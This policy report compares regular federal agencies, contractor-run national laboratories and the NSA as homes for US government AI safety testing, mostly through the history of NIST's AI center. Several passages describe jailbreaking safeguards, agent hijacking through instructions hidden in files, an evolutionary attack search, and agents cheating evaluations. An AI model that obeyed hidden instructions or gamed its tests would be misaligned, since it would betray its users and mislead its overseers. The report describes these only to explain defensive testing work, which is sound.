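# National laboratories and regular agencies as homes for government AI safety research

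## What national laboratories and regular agencies are, and what work needs a home

Government AI safety research is work that a state funds or does itself to learn whether AI models are dangerous and how to make them safer. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A common form is pre-deployment evaluation, in which a model is tested for dangerous abilities or behavior before its developer releases it. Private companies build these models and run their own tests, but a government that wants its own results needs an institution to produce them.

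The United States has given AI safety work to several institutions, including a testing center at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (the NIST center); the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency; and the 17 national laboratories of the Department of Energy (DOE). A proposed National AI Laboratory would also be under the Commerce Department. Britain put its AI safety institute inside a ministry.

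Most of these hosts take one of two legal forms. A regular agency is a government body whose civil servants work under the ordinary federal rules on hiring, pay, purchasing and budgets. Nearly every national laboratory is a site that the government owns and a company, university or consortium runs under contract. Which kind of institution should do a government's AI safety work?

People concerned with AI risk first raised the question as a doubt about whether governments can do good technical research at all. An early forum post, *Examples of governments doing good in house (or contracted) technical research*, listed cases its author happened to know. One reason for asking was the evaluation of AI models, which the author thought a government could probably contract out. Another was the possibility that governments would come to lead the development of transformative AI. The contracted examples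 included the Sandia and Livermore laboratories. The in-house examples included the Environmental Protection Agency's large staff of environmental scientists, the Federal Reserve's economists, and NICE, the British body that assesses whether medical treatments are worth their cost. The author saw "no obvious pattern" in which approach succeeds more often, though defense dominated the list and independent agencies seemed to do somewhat better than others.

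These are one person's impressions, not backed by any measure of quality, and at least one detail is out of date (Lockheed Martin no longer runs Sandia). Still, one of the strongest in-house examples, the Federal Reserve, is not a regular agency in the sense used here, because it funds itself from its own income and sets its own salaries. Its record suggests that the rules on money and staff may matter more than whether the researchers are government employees.

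### How a regular agency works

If a regular agency wants to hire someone who can design tests for a frontier model and the job is in the competitive civil service, it must announce the vacancy publicly and apply the eligibility requirements of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel office. Agencies keep some discretion over their own practices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service*. OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* gives a fiscal year 2024 baseline of 101 days to fill a job and sets a target of 80 days for 2026 and 2027. OPM has called the process inefficient and admitted that it struggles to attract top candidates.

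Pay is probably the harder problem. Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, which sets pay by grade and adds a supplement based on where they work. By law, the total may not exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top officials. That limit is $197,200 for 2026, according to *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (Kupor, 2025). Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more.

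Some federal pay can exceed the ceiling, but not by much. Senior-level and scientific posts can pay up to $228,000 at agencies with a certified appraisal system. Total pay for the year is capped at $253,100 for most employees and at $292,300 for people in those senior posts at certified agencies. Anyone whose basic pay reaches $197,220 also faces restrictions on what they may do after leaving government, which could deter a researcher who expects to return to an AI company. The Commerce Department has an alternative pay system with a few wide bands instead of the usual grades, but the top band in the department's *Standard Pay Tables* (2026) ends at the same $197,200.

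The pay ceiling is also unlikely to rise much soon. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *'Critical employees will begin to retire'* that President Trump's pay plan for 2027 would deny most federal workers a raise. Wagner (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call on leadership to override Trump's planned pay freeze* that members of both parties then asked congressional leaders to authorize a raise of at least 3.8%.

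The agency's money comes from annual appropriations, the spending laws that Congress passes for each fiscal year, often late. In November 2025 Congress passed a stopgap law instead, which settled the pay freeze for senior political appointees only through January 30, 2026, according to a note to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026). An office that plans a five-year research program depends on Congress to renew the program's funding in each new vote.

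When the agency buys computing time or outside expertise, it follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. The default is full and open competition among suppliers, which takes time. The law firm Wiley, in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), described proposals to revise 20 parts of the regulation, with no date for the final rules.

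These procedures are slow, but advertising jobs publicly and awarding contracts by competition make it harder to hand out either as a favor, and a yearly vote lets elected representatives stop a program they no longer want. Civil servants, unlike contractors, can also make decisions that bind other people.

### How a contractor-run laboratory works

The national laboratories began as a way around a shortage of talent inside government. During the Second World War, the Army Corps of Engineers had to produce an atomic bomb, but the federal government lacked the physicists and manufacturing engineers. The Corps managed the project and hired universities and industrial firms to do the rest. According to the Department of Energy (DOE) document *Discussion of the Origin, Characteristics, and Significance* (2007), the speed of the result impressed Congress enough that it carried the model into the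 Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, and DOE later inherited it. By 2007, DOE had about 14,000 employees, while the contractors running its sites had about 100,000.

One of the two sets of rules that overlap at a national laboratory covers federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). A private or university operator runs each FFRDC under a long-term agreement with a sponsor, the agency that sets its mission, funds it and oversees its work. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, counted 41 of them, 16 under DOE. Together they did more than $31 billion of federally funded research and development in fiscal year 2024. Their share of all such work has grown from 5% in 1953 to 17%. Some FFRDCs, such as the RAND Corporation's Project Air Force, are centers for study and analysis and have little in common with a weapons laboratory.

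The other set of rules covers the management and operating contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.6* (2026) defines this as an agreement under which a contractor operates a research, production or testing establishment that the government owns or controls. Under the Department of Energy's *970.3501-3 Reviewing FFRDC's*, every FFRDC that DOE sponsors is run under such a contract. The National Energy Technology Laboratory, the one national laboratory outside the system, is federally managed and legally closer to a regular agency.

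The government owns or controls the site, and the contractor employs the people who work there. DOE usually requires the winning bidder to set up a separate company for that one site, and the scientists work for this company. Because they are not federal employees, many federal limits on pay and hiring do not apply to them. When the contract changes hands, the workforce stays, so a physicist can spend a whole career at one laboratory under several employers.

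DOE chooses the subjects and objectives, and the contractor decides how to reach them. In 1951 the Atomic Energy Commission compared this relationship to that between an industrial company and its branch offices. The Supreme Court found in 1982 that the contractors had "substantial autonomy" in their operations and purchasing. But DOE assigns the work, reviews executives' pay, oversees safety and security, and has its inspector general audit the accounts. Official reviews have questioned how much freedom this leaves the contractors.

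The operator spends government money almost directly. It writes checks on a special account, and the Treasury covers them overnight. The operator can earn a fee on top of its costs, and it can lose some or all of that fee for failures specified in the contract.

A laboratory's budget is usually a line in DOE's own budget, so it depends on a yearly vote in Congress even though a contractor manages the laboratory. Its funding is therefore about as stable as political support for the subject it studies. The DOE Office of Science's *FY 2027 Request Narrative BIB* proposes cutting that office's budget, which funds much of the laboratories' basic research, by 13.5%, from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion. According to E&E News' *How Chris Wright is remaking the national labs*, the renewable energy laboratory in Colorado laid off 114 employees in May 2025 to fit the administration's priorities. Pacific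 Northwest National Laboratory faced a proposed cut of more than 30% in the same period, while Los Alamos and Livermore stood to gain.

Sponsors can replace an operator but rarely do. An FFRDC agreement may last at most five years, and the sponsor must review it before renewing, but in practice operators stay much longer. The DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts* lists Stanford University's contract for the SLAC accelerator laboratory as dating from 1962, with no competition since. Newer contracts often start with a five-year term, and the operator can earn up to 15 more years.

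DOE can dismiss a contractor that runs a laboratory badly, but the threat is weak. After health and safety problems at Los Alamos, DOE held a competition and in 2018 gave the contract to a new consortium, Triad National Security. One of Triad's three members, the University of California, had also been part of the previous management. In 2009 DOE estimated that a competition took about 18 months of its staff's time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. Gallo reports that DOE also conceded that new operators had mostly not outperformed the old ones.

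### What a laboratory may not do

An FFRDC gets unusual access to government information and to information that companies have supplied in confidence. In exchange, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *35.017 Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* requires it to act in the public interest with objectivity and independence, avoid organizational conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. Under the older wording, the government does not intend an FFRDC to use its privileged position to compete with the private sector. The interim rewrite in *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025) changes this to "must not". The sponsoring agreement also has to bar the FFRDC from bidding against other firms for ordinary federal contracts.

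This restriction is attractive for AI testing because a company that hands over an unreleased model has less to fear from a tester that is barred from becoming its rival. But the ban on bidding does not cover the operator's parent organization or the parent's other subsidiaries. If the parent had its own AI business, the sponsor would have to address that through the conflict-of-interest rules.

The same restriction can also count against using a laboratory. An FFRDC may work for agencies other than its sponsor only when the private sector cannot supply the work, and private organizations already evaluate AI models. The Defense Business Board, a group of business leaders that advises the Pentagon, raised a similar objection in 2016, judging that for-profit firms could provide most of the technical services for which the government had once needed an FFRDC. It accepted that conflicts of interest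 and access to confidential information were often still good reasons to use one. Both reasons would seem to apply to testing an unreleased model with secret data, but neither would apply to running a published benchmark.

The other limit concerns inherently governmental functions, the decisions that only government officials may make. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026) lists examples, including determining agency policy, deciding what regulations contain, and approving federal licenses and inspections. Under a further limit, management and operating contracts may not cover the use of regulatory powers in the government's name. Contractors may still do much of the work that leads up to such decisions, including carrying out inspections, analyzing options and helping to develop regulations, so long as an official decides.

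Falcone (2025), Livermore's deputy director for science and technology, made the same distinction in *How National Labs Drive U.S. Scientific Leadership*. The laboratories do science to answer policymakers' questions, she said, "but we are not policymakers here at the laboratory."

The line is harder to apply in a highly technical field. If a laboratory reports that a model can help someone build a weapon, and nobody at the agency can check the finding, the official who signs the decision adds little to it. The regulation partly addresses this. Before giving work to a contractor, an agency must state in writing that none of it is inherently governmental, and in doing so it should consider how far the contractor's product will restrict officials' discretion. An agency that wants to create a new FFRDC must also ensure that the government has enough expertise to judge the center's work. So even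 a government that sends all its AI testing to laboratories will need to employ some experts directly.

To create an FFRDC, the sponsor also has to verify that no existing source can meet the need effectively, publish a notice at least 90 days ahead unless a law requires the new center, notify the White House science office and set up cost controls. Every year since 1993, Congress has banned the Defense Department from establishing new FFRDCs.

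A regular agency can, however, sponsor a research center run by a contractor. The MITRE Corporation runs NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which spent $23.6 million in federal research funds in fiscal year 2024, compared with nearly $4.6 billion at Sandia. A government can therefore combine the two forms, with civil servants making the decisions and a contractor's staff doing the research.

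### Five tasks

"AI safety work" covers several jobs that have little in common, and a good home for one may be a bad home for another. This section distinguishes five.

Some testing depends on classified knowledge. To find out whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know which of its answers are right, and the people who know are mostly staff with security clearances at the weapons laboratories and the agencies that work with them. Testing a model's knowledge of cyberattack methods that intelligence agencies keep secret is difficult for the same reason. Even the list of test questions can be sensitive, because it shows what the government considers important. This work needs cleared people and secure computers, and much of it will never be public.

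Long-term research on understanding and aligning models is almost the opposite. Aligning a model means getting it to pursue what its developers and users intend, and understanding it means working out what happens inside it when it produces an answer. Nobody can say in advance which approaches will succeed. Researchers need years of support, a lot of computing power and close contact with colleagues elsewhere, and most of them need to publish. In principle, FFRDCs exist to meet needs like these.

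Writing standards means agreeing on how to test, what to measure and how to report results, so that a finding from one laboratory means the same thing in another. A standard is useful only if companies and foreign governments adopt it, so the host must consult widely and show its reasoning. It also helps if nobody suspects the host of favoring one developer or collecting intelligence.

Incident response begins after something has gone wrong, such as an AI agent breaking into a computer system or users finding a way to extract dangerous instructions from a released model. Someone then has to examine the model and its records within hours or days, warn the organizations at risk and advise on a fix. A long-term research contract is little help if each new assignment under it needs several signatures.

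Deciding whether a developer may release a model is a different kind of job. Science informs the decision, but whoever makes it has to weigh a danger against a benefit and bind a company that may disagree. Where a law requires official approval for release, granting or refusing that approval is a licensing action, and under American rules an official has to take it, though a laboratory can supply the evidence.

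### What to look for in a host

An institution's mission is the first consideration, because staff give it their best attention. Several national laboratories focus on nuclear weapons, and others on energy or basic physics. Falcone described Livermore's AI work as tied to high-performance computing and the simulation of physical processes. That is serious AI research, but it differs from studying whether a chatbot would deceive its users.

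Steady funding helps attract talent, because researchers who can choose their employer will avoid one that may lose its money next year. The pay ceiling puts regular agencies at a clear disadvantage in hiring. The laboratories' funding advantage is smaller than it looks, for the reasons already given.

Computing power and secure facilities are the laboratories' most tangible assets. They take years to build, which is a strong argument for any host that already has them. However, a machine built to simulate nuclear explosions may not suit experiments on the newest AI models, and a secure site is a burden for work that does not need secrecy.

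This work is worth little without access to the companies' models. A host can get access by legal power or by consent. A host that relies on consent must be one companies will tolerate, so it has to protect their secrets and not waste their time. Falcone acknowledged that companies have told the laboratories they would like to work together but that getting permission takes too long. Speed matters most in responding to incidents, but a slow host will also miss the short period between a model's completion and its release.

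An independent host should be able to publish findings that embarrass a company or the government. A laboratory's staff are one step further from elected officials than civil servants are, but the sponsor still assigns the work and pays for it. Voluntary access can make a host dependent on companies, because a tester who needs a developer's goodwill to get access to the next model has a reason to go easy on the current one.

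Openness lets outsiders check the work, but it conflicts with the secrecy that classified testing requires. Legal authority matters for any task that involves compelling a company to act. Regular agencies can hold this authority if Congress grants it, but laboratories cannot. No institution is likely to do well on all of these criteria, and their importance varies by task.

### The case for the laboratories

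The argument for national laboratories is that they combine a public mission with freedom in management, which few organizations have together. A company can pay well and move quickly, but it answers to its owners. A regular agency serves the public, but it cannot match company salaries and has to hire and buy under rules that were not written with frontier AI in mind. A laboratory, on this view, works for the government on problems the government chooses, while its operator recruits and manages much as a private employer would. It also has large computers and staff with security clearances, and its long relationship with its sponsor allows research that takes a decade. This is how the model ought to work, and the argument would be weak if DOE's supervision had taken away most of the freedom, if the laboratories' older missions crowded out AI, or if regular agencies had done the same work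 well despite their rules.

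## The AI testing center at the US standards agency

The small center at NIST, which develops measurement methods and technical standards, is the main American test of whether a regular agency can do AI safety work despite its rules. Since 2023 the center has had three names and at least four heads, and it has served two presidents who wanted different things from it.

### Three names in three years

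The center grew out of an executive order by President Biden, and the Commerce Department announced it on November 1, 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), its original job was to help set standards for testing models and keeping them safe and secure. It was also meant to work on standards for verifying content made by AI, and to give researchers places to test for new risks. Three months later, the department set up a consortium around the institute, with more than 280 companies, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, to work on guidelines for measuring AI.

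In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute published its first two pre-deployment evaluations that November and December.

Congress had not passed a law establishing the institute. Brookings described it in March 2025 as existing "on a temporary basis" and urged Congress to make it permanent. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House's AI task force, had tried to establish and fund it through a spending bill in 2024, and in February 2025 he promised to try again.

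By then President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order and told agencies to review everything they had done under it. The institute's director left in early 2025, and NIST cut staff around the same time. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. It was to be the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that the center had been expected to shift from AI safety to speeding up AI.

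That expectation was partly right. In March 2026, NIST presented the center's five focus areas to the agency's outside advisers (NIST 2026). Four were spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and protecting American AI from adversaries. The fifth, secure deployment, is the closest to the center's original mission.

But the testing continued and then expanded. On May 5, 2026, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on leading models that were still unreleased. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were still in effect in updated form, a spokesperson told Axios, so the center had agreements with five leading American developers.

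On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in official documents other than laws. NIST's page for the center now gives its full name as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the new term for now covers the same systems that federal law already defines as AI. The new name does not mean that the center has begun to specialize in machines far more intelligent than people, which is what "superintelligence" usually means.

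### Money and staff

The center has a small budget. For fiscal year 2026, Congress set aside up to $10 million for it, out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, according to Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives NIST's own figure as $11.0 million and the administration's request for 2027 as $28.0 million. The think tank IFP puts the operating budget at $15 million, perhaps because it counts money from other sources.

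The table combines the figures from Gates and Szakal with those in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|
| The center's budget | $11.0 million | $28.0 million |
| Budget for all NIST work on AI | $56.0 million | $73.0 million |
| Positions in all NIST work on AI | 93 | 127 |
| Budget for NIST's laboratory programs | $843.9 million | $729.2 million |
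| Positions in NIST's main research account | 2,450 | 2,484 |

The request for all of NIST's AI work rises by $17 million, the same amount as the request for the center, so the center would receive the whole increase. Most of the 34 new positions would presumably go there too. At most 93 people now work on AI across NIST, including the center's staff.

The cuts of 2025 reduced NIST's main research account from 2,675 positions in fiscal 2025 to 2,450 the next year. Many of the lost positions were probably already empty when NIST removed them, because the account paid for only 2,218 full-time equivalents of work in 2025 and the 2026 budget allows for slightly more, 2,281. The group of programs that includes AI shrank less than the rest, from 385 positions to 373.

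The administration proposed to more than double the center while shrinking the rest of the agency. Congress makes the final decision on funding. Gates and Szakal reported in June that the House's draft would give NIST's laboratory programs $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration requested.

Even $28 million would be modest. IFP estimates that the center needs at least $84 million a year to do all the AI readiness work it is assigned in the administration's AI Action Plan, a list of policies from July 2025. IFP is campaigning for more funding, so its estimate may be high, but other comparisons also suggest that the budget is small. The cybersecurity center that MITRE runs for NIST spent more than twice the AI center's current budget in fiscal 2024. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, the British counterpart's budget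 is about eight times as large as the AI center's.

### How the center tests a model

The center cannot require developers to provide their models, so an evaluation starts with an agreement. The center signs memoranda of understanding with developers that give it access to models before and after release. The developers also waive the terms of service that would otherwise forbid testers to attack a model or jailbreak it (trick it into breaking its rules).

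Developers often give testers a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A finished model may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent even though it is capable of doing so. Testers want to measure that capability because someone may later find a way around the refusal.

The center then runs automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics. With experts from other agencies, it also assesses whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons. Separate tests measure how easily an attacker can take control of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. Scores mean little on their own, so in its published evaluations the center has run the same tests on earlier or rival models.

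After testing, the center shares the results confidentially with the developer so that the developer can improve its safeguards. It also sends findings to national security agencies and may test the model again after release. The center itself cannot stop or delay a release at any point.

In the first of the two evaluations from 2024, testers examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, as well as how well its safeguards worked, and compared it with the previous Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. According to Brookings, the upgraded model had improved in every area of ability. But testers got past its safeguards with publicly available jailbreaks, and the model then gave answers that it should have withheld.

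The second evaluation covered OpenAI's o1 in three areas, leaving out safeguards, and compared it with four other models. It outperformed them in some areas and did worse in others. The institute published this report on December 18, 2024, 13 days after OpenAI had released the full model. The developer and the government can therefore learn the results of a pre-deployment evaluation before release, while the public learns nothing until afterwards.

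Both models are long obsolete, but the first report is still useful evidence on whether voluntary access makes a tester lenient toward companies. In it, the institute published an embarrassing result about one of the only two companies that had signed agreements with it, and the company did not withdraw.

Some of the center's more original work concerns the hijacking of AI agents. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or document, and an agent that reads it may follow them instead of its user's wishes. To study this, the center built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It described its first experiments in January 2025 and released improved test code.

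NIST told its advisers that security benchmarks often make models look more robust than they are, because a fixed list of attacks doesn't account for a real attacker trying something else when the first attempt fails. The center responded with a program that searches for attacks by an evolutionary method, using the more successful attempts as the starting point for new ones. The center can then measure how much searching it takes to break each model. The program found strong attacks against leading models, and the Chinese models it tested were much easier to hijack than the American ones.

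AI agents can also distort test results by cheating to raise their scores, and the center has published research on how they do this on standard evaluations. A tester who misses the cheating will overestimate what the agent can do.

### Borrowing expertise from the rest of the government

A center with $11 million cannot employ its own nuclear weapon designers. It gets such knowledge through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it has chaired since November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the first members:

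- the Defense Department, with its chief AI office and the National Security Agency
- the Energy Department, along with ten national laboratories
- Homeland Security, with its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026, people from more than ten agencies were taking part. The members contribute specialists and equipment, and together they develop test methods, assess risks and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. Their subjects include nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

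TRAINS reduces the need to choose between an agency and a laboratory because it combines the two. The NIST center negotiates with the companies, chooses methods and coordinates, while the laboratories and other agencies supply knowledge that NIST lacks. The May 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, although the center is assigned to lead unclassified evaluations and Executive Order 14409 gives the lead on classified ones to the National Security Agency.

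The center also relies on research and data agreements with METR and SecureBio, two nonprofits that evaluate AI risks, and with RAND, Carnegie Mellon University and the data company Scale AI, among others. These agreements give it access to private benchmarks that it could not afford to build. In October 2026 Scale published the first benchmark from its partnership with the center. The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

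This arrangement lets the center do more with a small budget, but relying on Scale creates a possible conflict of interest, because Scale also sells its services to AI developers. The rules for FFRDCs exist partly to keep such commercial ties away from the government's research.

### What the public gets to see

The center publishes less about American models than it did in 2024. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told it to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models. This claim comes from a newspaper report based on several unnamed people, relayed in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By November ABC News was reporting that the center "has stopped publishing its research."

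The publications listed by NIST include an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that the center tested in April 2026, and later assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, released in June and August. The center has also published joint work with its British counterpart and, since its latest name change, advice on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing.

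The halt therefore seems to apply mainly to reports on the leading American models. Confidentiality is an innocent explanation for part of the difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro and the two GLM models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and the center can test them without a company's permission or any duty of confidentiality. American companies share their unreleased models under agreements that promise confidentiality. But the 2024 agreements did not prevent the institute from publishing its findings on Claude and o1, so confidentiality alone cannot explain the halt.

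The center's testing guidance has been less affected. In early 2026 the center published a draft on automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft as a first attempt to make results valid, transparent and reproducible. Other documents cover evaluation statistics and monitoring models after release.

On November 24, 2026, the center added a draft on measuring uplift, the difference a model makes to what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, with comments due by February 22, 2027. Safety testers are usually concerned with whether someone with no training gets further toward building a weapon with the model than without it.

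A benchmark alone cannot show how much a model would help someone carry out a biological attack. A model may score well on a biology exam and still add little for a person who can already search the internet. Brookings cites a 2024 RAND study that found some evidence that the language models of the time might not make a biological attack any easier for unskilled people than the internet did. Models have improved enormously since, so the finding is weak evidence about today's risk, but comparing models with the internet is still the right approach. Measuring uplift properly means studying people as well as models, which is slow and expensive. Getting testers to agree on a method is ordinary work for a standards agency.

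### The case for a standards agency

NIST's best qualification is its experience measuring technology for people who have to rely on it. Brookings pointed to NIST's facial recognition tests. Since 2017, developers have voluntarily submitted their algorithms to NIST, which has ranked the algorithms by how accurately they identify people of different sexes, ages and racial backgrounds. Buyers use the rankings to choose a product. Brookings argued that a center at NIST could do the same for general-purpose models.

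The comparison with facial recognition testing is encouraging, but it has limits. Testers can check whether a facial recognition system identifies the right person, but they have no agreed measure of how dangerous an AI model is. The facial recognition rankings are also public, which gives a developer with a good product a commercial reason to take part. A company that submits an unreleased model to the center gets confidential advice and some goodwill in Washington, but usually no public result to show its customers.

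The second argument is that companies will trust an agency that cannot punish them. NIST does not license AI models or fine their developers, so a company can reveal a dangerous flaw to its testers without telling a regulator. The center's record supports this argument fairly well. Companies have given it models with the safeguards removed, which few would want to give to a body that might use the results against them. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their agreements through a change of administration, and three more companies joined. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

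Another possible reason for OpenAI's enthusiasm is that a company that expects some form of government oversight may well prefer a tester with no power over its releases. Industry's trust helps the tester get access to models, but it is weak evidence that the testing is strict enough.

The agency can also bring many parties together. The consortium had grown to more than 290 organizations by March 2026, and the center received about 400 responses when it asked for views on the security of AI agents. A weapons laboratory would probably find it harder to attract that kind of participation.

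Neutrality is currently the weakest part of the case. The center's mission now includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. The AI Action Plan calls for the center to check Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks. These instructions do not make the center's technical findings wrong, since a Chinese model that is easy to hijack is dangerous whoever reports it. But a foreign government asked to adopt the center's methods may reasonably wonder whether the center is evaluating models impartially or advancing American interests.

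### What the center lacks

The center has no regulatory power, which attracts companies but leaves it with few options when one refuses to cooperate. It has some indirect influence through government purchasing because it has agreed to help evaluate AI products that the General Services Administration, the government's central buying agency, considers for federal use. That influence would matter little to a developer that does not need the government as a customer.

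In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an obscure export-control directive to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, according to 张's *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The department lifted the ban at the end of the month, once Lutnick was satisfied with the company's safety plan. The article reports that the center did not play a central role. It appears to be wrong about who ran the center before 2026, so its account calls for some caution. If it is right, the department that houses the center could take a model off the market and did so without relying much on its own testers.

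Hiring is the other practical weakness. The center recruits under the federal pay ceiling, and at the March 2026 meeting NIST asked its advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster. Politics has made this harder. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director and left after four days. Axios reported that he was pushed out, and 张, citing The Washington Post, says this was because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in conflict. Many of the people who know how frontier models work have worked for the companies that build them. If the government can reject candidates whenever it is in conflict with a former employer of theirs, the center will struggle to find qualified staff even if it can offer higher salaries.

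### Does this history show that agencies are politically fragile?

Within six months of a new president taking office in 2025, the institute had lost its director, its name and its stated focus on safety, and its parent agency was losing staff. People who favor putting AI safety work outside the regular agencies can cite this as evidence that long-term research needs a home that a new administration cannot redirect.

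Later events do not fit the argument if "fragile" means that the work stops. The number of leading developers with public agreements rose from two to five, the center completed more than 40 evaluations, and TRAINS gained members. The administration that removed "safety" from the name also proposed increasing the budget to two and a half times its size. A likely reason is that officials who cared little for the old institute's language still wanted to know whether a new model could break into computer networks. Work can survive much political change if it answers a question the government is asking.

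The center's leadership was much less stable. Chris Fall succeeded Burns. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Fall resigned in July, after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In November the center still had no permanent director. 张 reported that a White House plan that July for coordinating the handling of software vulnerabilities did not name the center among the participating agencies.

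The center is also becoming less separate from the president's staff. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

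All of these accounts rest on unnamed sources. Critics of the change quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that a center closer to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since an office can gain influence over policy while losing the freedom to publish its findings.

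Political change has done more damage to the center's independence than to its output, which is a real disadvantage of a regular agency. The center's staff answer to the president through the commerce secretary, and that chain of command can remove a director in four days or stop a series of reports. At a national laboratory, the contractor employs the director, which probably makes a sudden dismissal harder.

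Still, the center is a poor example of how secure an agency can be. It began without a statute, so a commerce secretary could rename it and rewrite its mission without asking Congress. A law could give the director a fixed term and require the center to publish its findings, with exceptions for secrets. Moving the work to a laboratory would not by itself provide either protection. Having a contractor run the renewable energy laboratory in Colorado did not shield it from a change in political priorities.

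## Classified testing led by the National Security Agency

In May 2026, the NIST center signed agreements with three more developers. That month, the Washington Post reported that spy agencies and the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). President Trump settled much of the dispute on June 2 with Executive Order 14409, which gave the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading role in classified testing. The NSA, part of the Defense Department, collects foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.

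The order followed Anthropic's discovery that its Claude Mythos model could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic delayed the model's release and gave a preview to 150 major players in cyber defense so they could start fixing the flaws (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026).

### The terms of the order

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told the Treasury secretary, the NSA's director and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, to set up a secret test and a voluntary program within 60 days, by August 1.

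The test is a classified benchmarking process for models' "advanced cyber capabilities." The officials also had to choose a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The order defines neither term. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and other defense officials. The order's wording strictly refers to setting the threshold, but Breaking Defense and the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor both read it as also covering the decision on which models are covered.

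Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early so they can strengthen their defenses. The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to those partners, which may be well before the public gets it.

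An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before he was due to sign, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, an adviser who had reportedly led opposition to that draft, said the shorter period would let companies take part "without delaying new model releases."

NIST has only a consulting role. The three lead agencies must consult its director, among other officials, on the design of the benchmark and the framework, but the NSA's director need not consult NIST's director on the determination. The order does not mention the NIST center.

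The order also rules out any reading that would create mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created it by executive order without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. He also provided no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that this left it unclear what resources would be available to build the benchmark and which organizations should do the technical work.

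### After the August deadline

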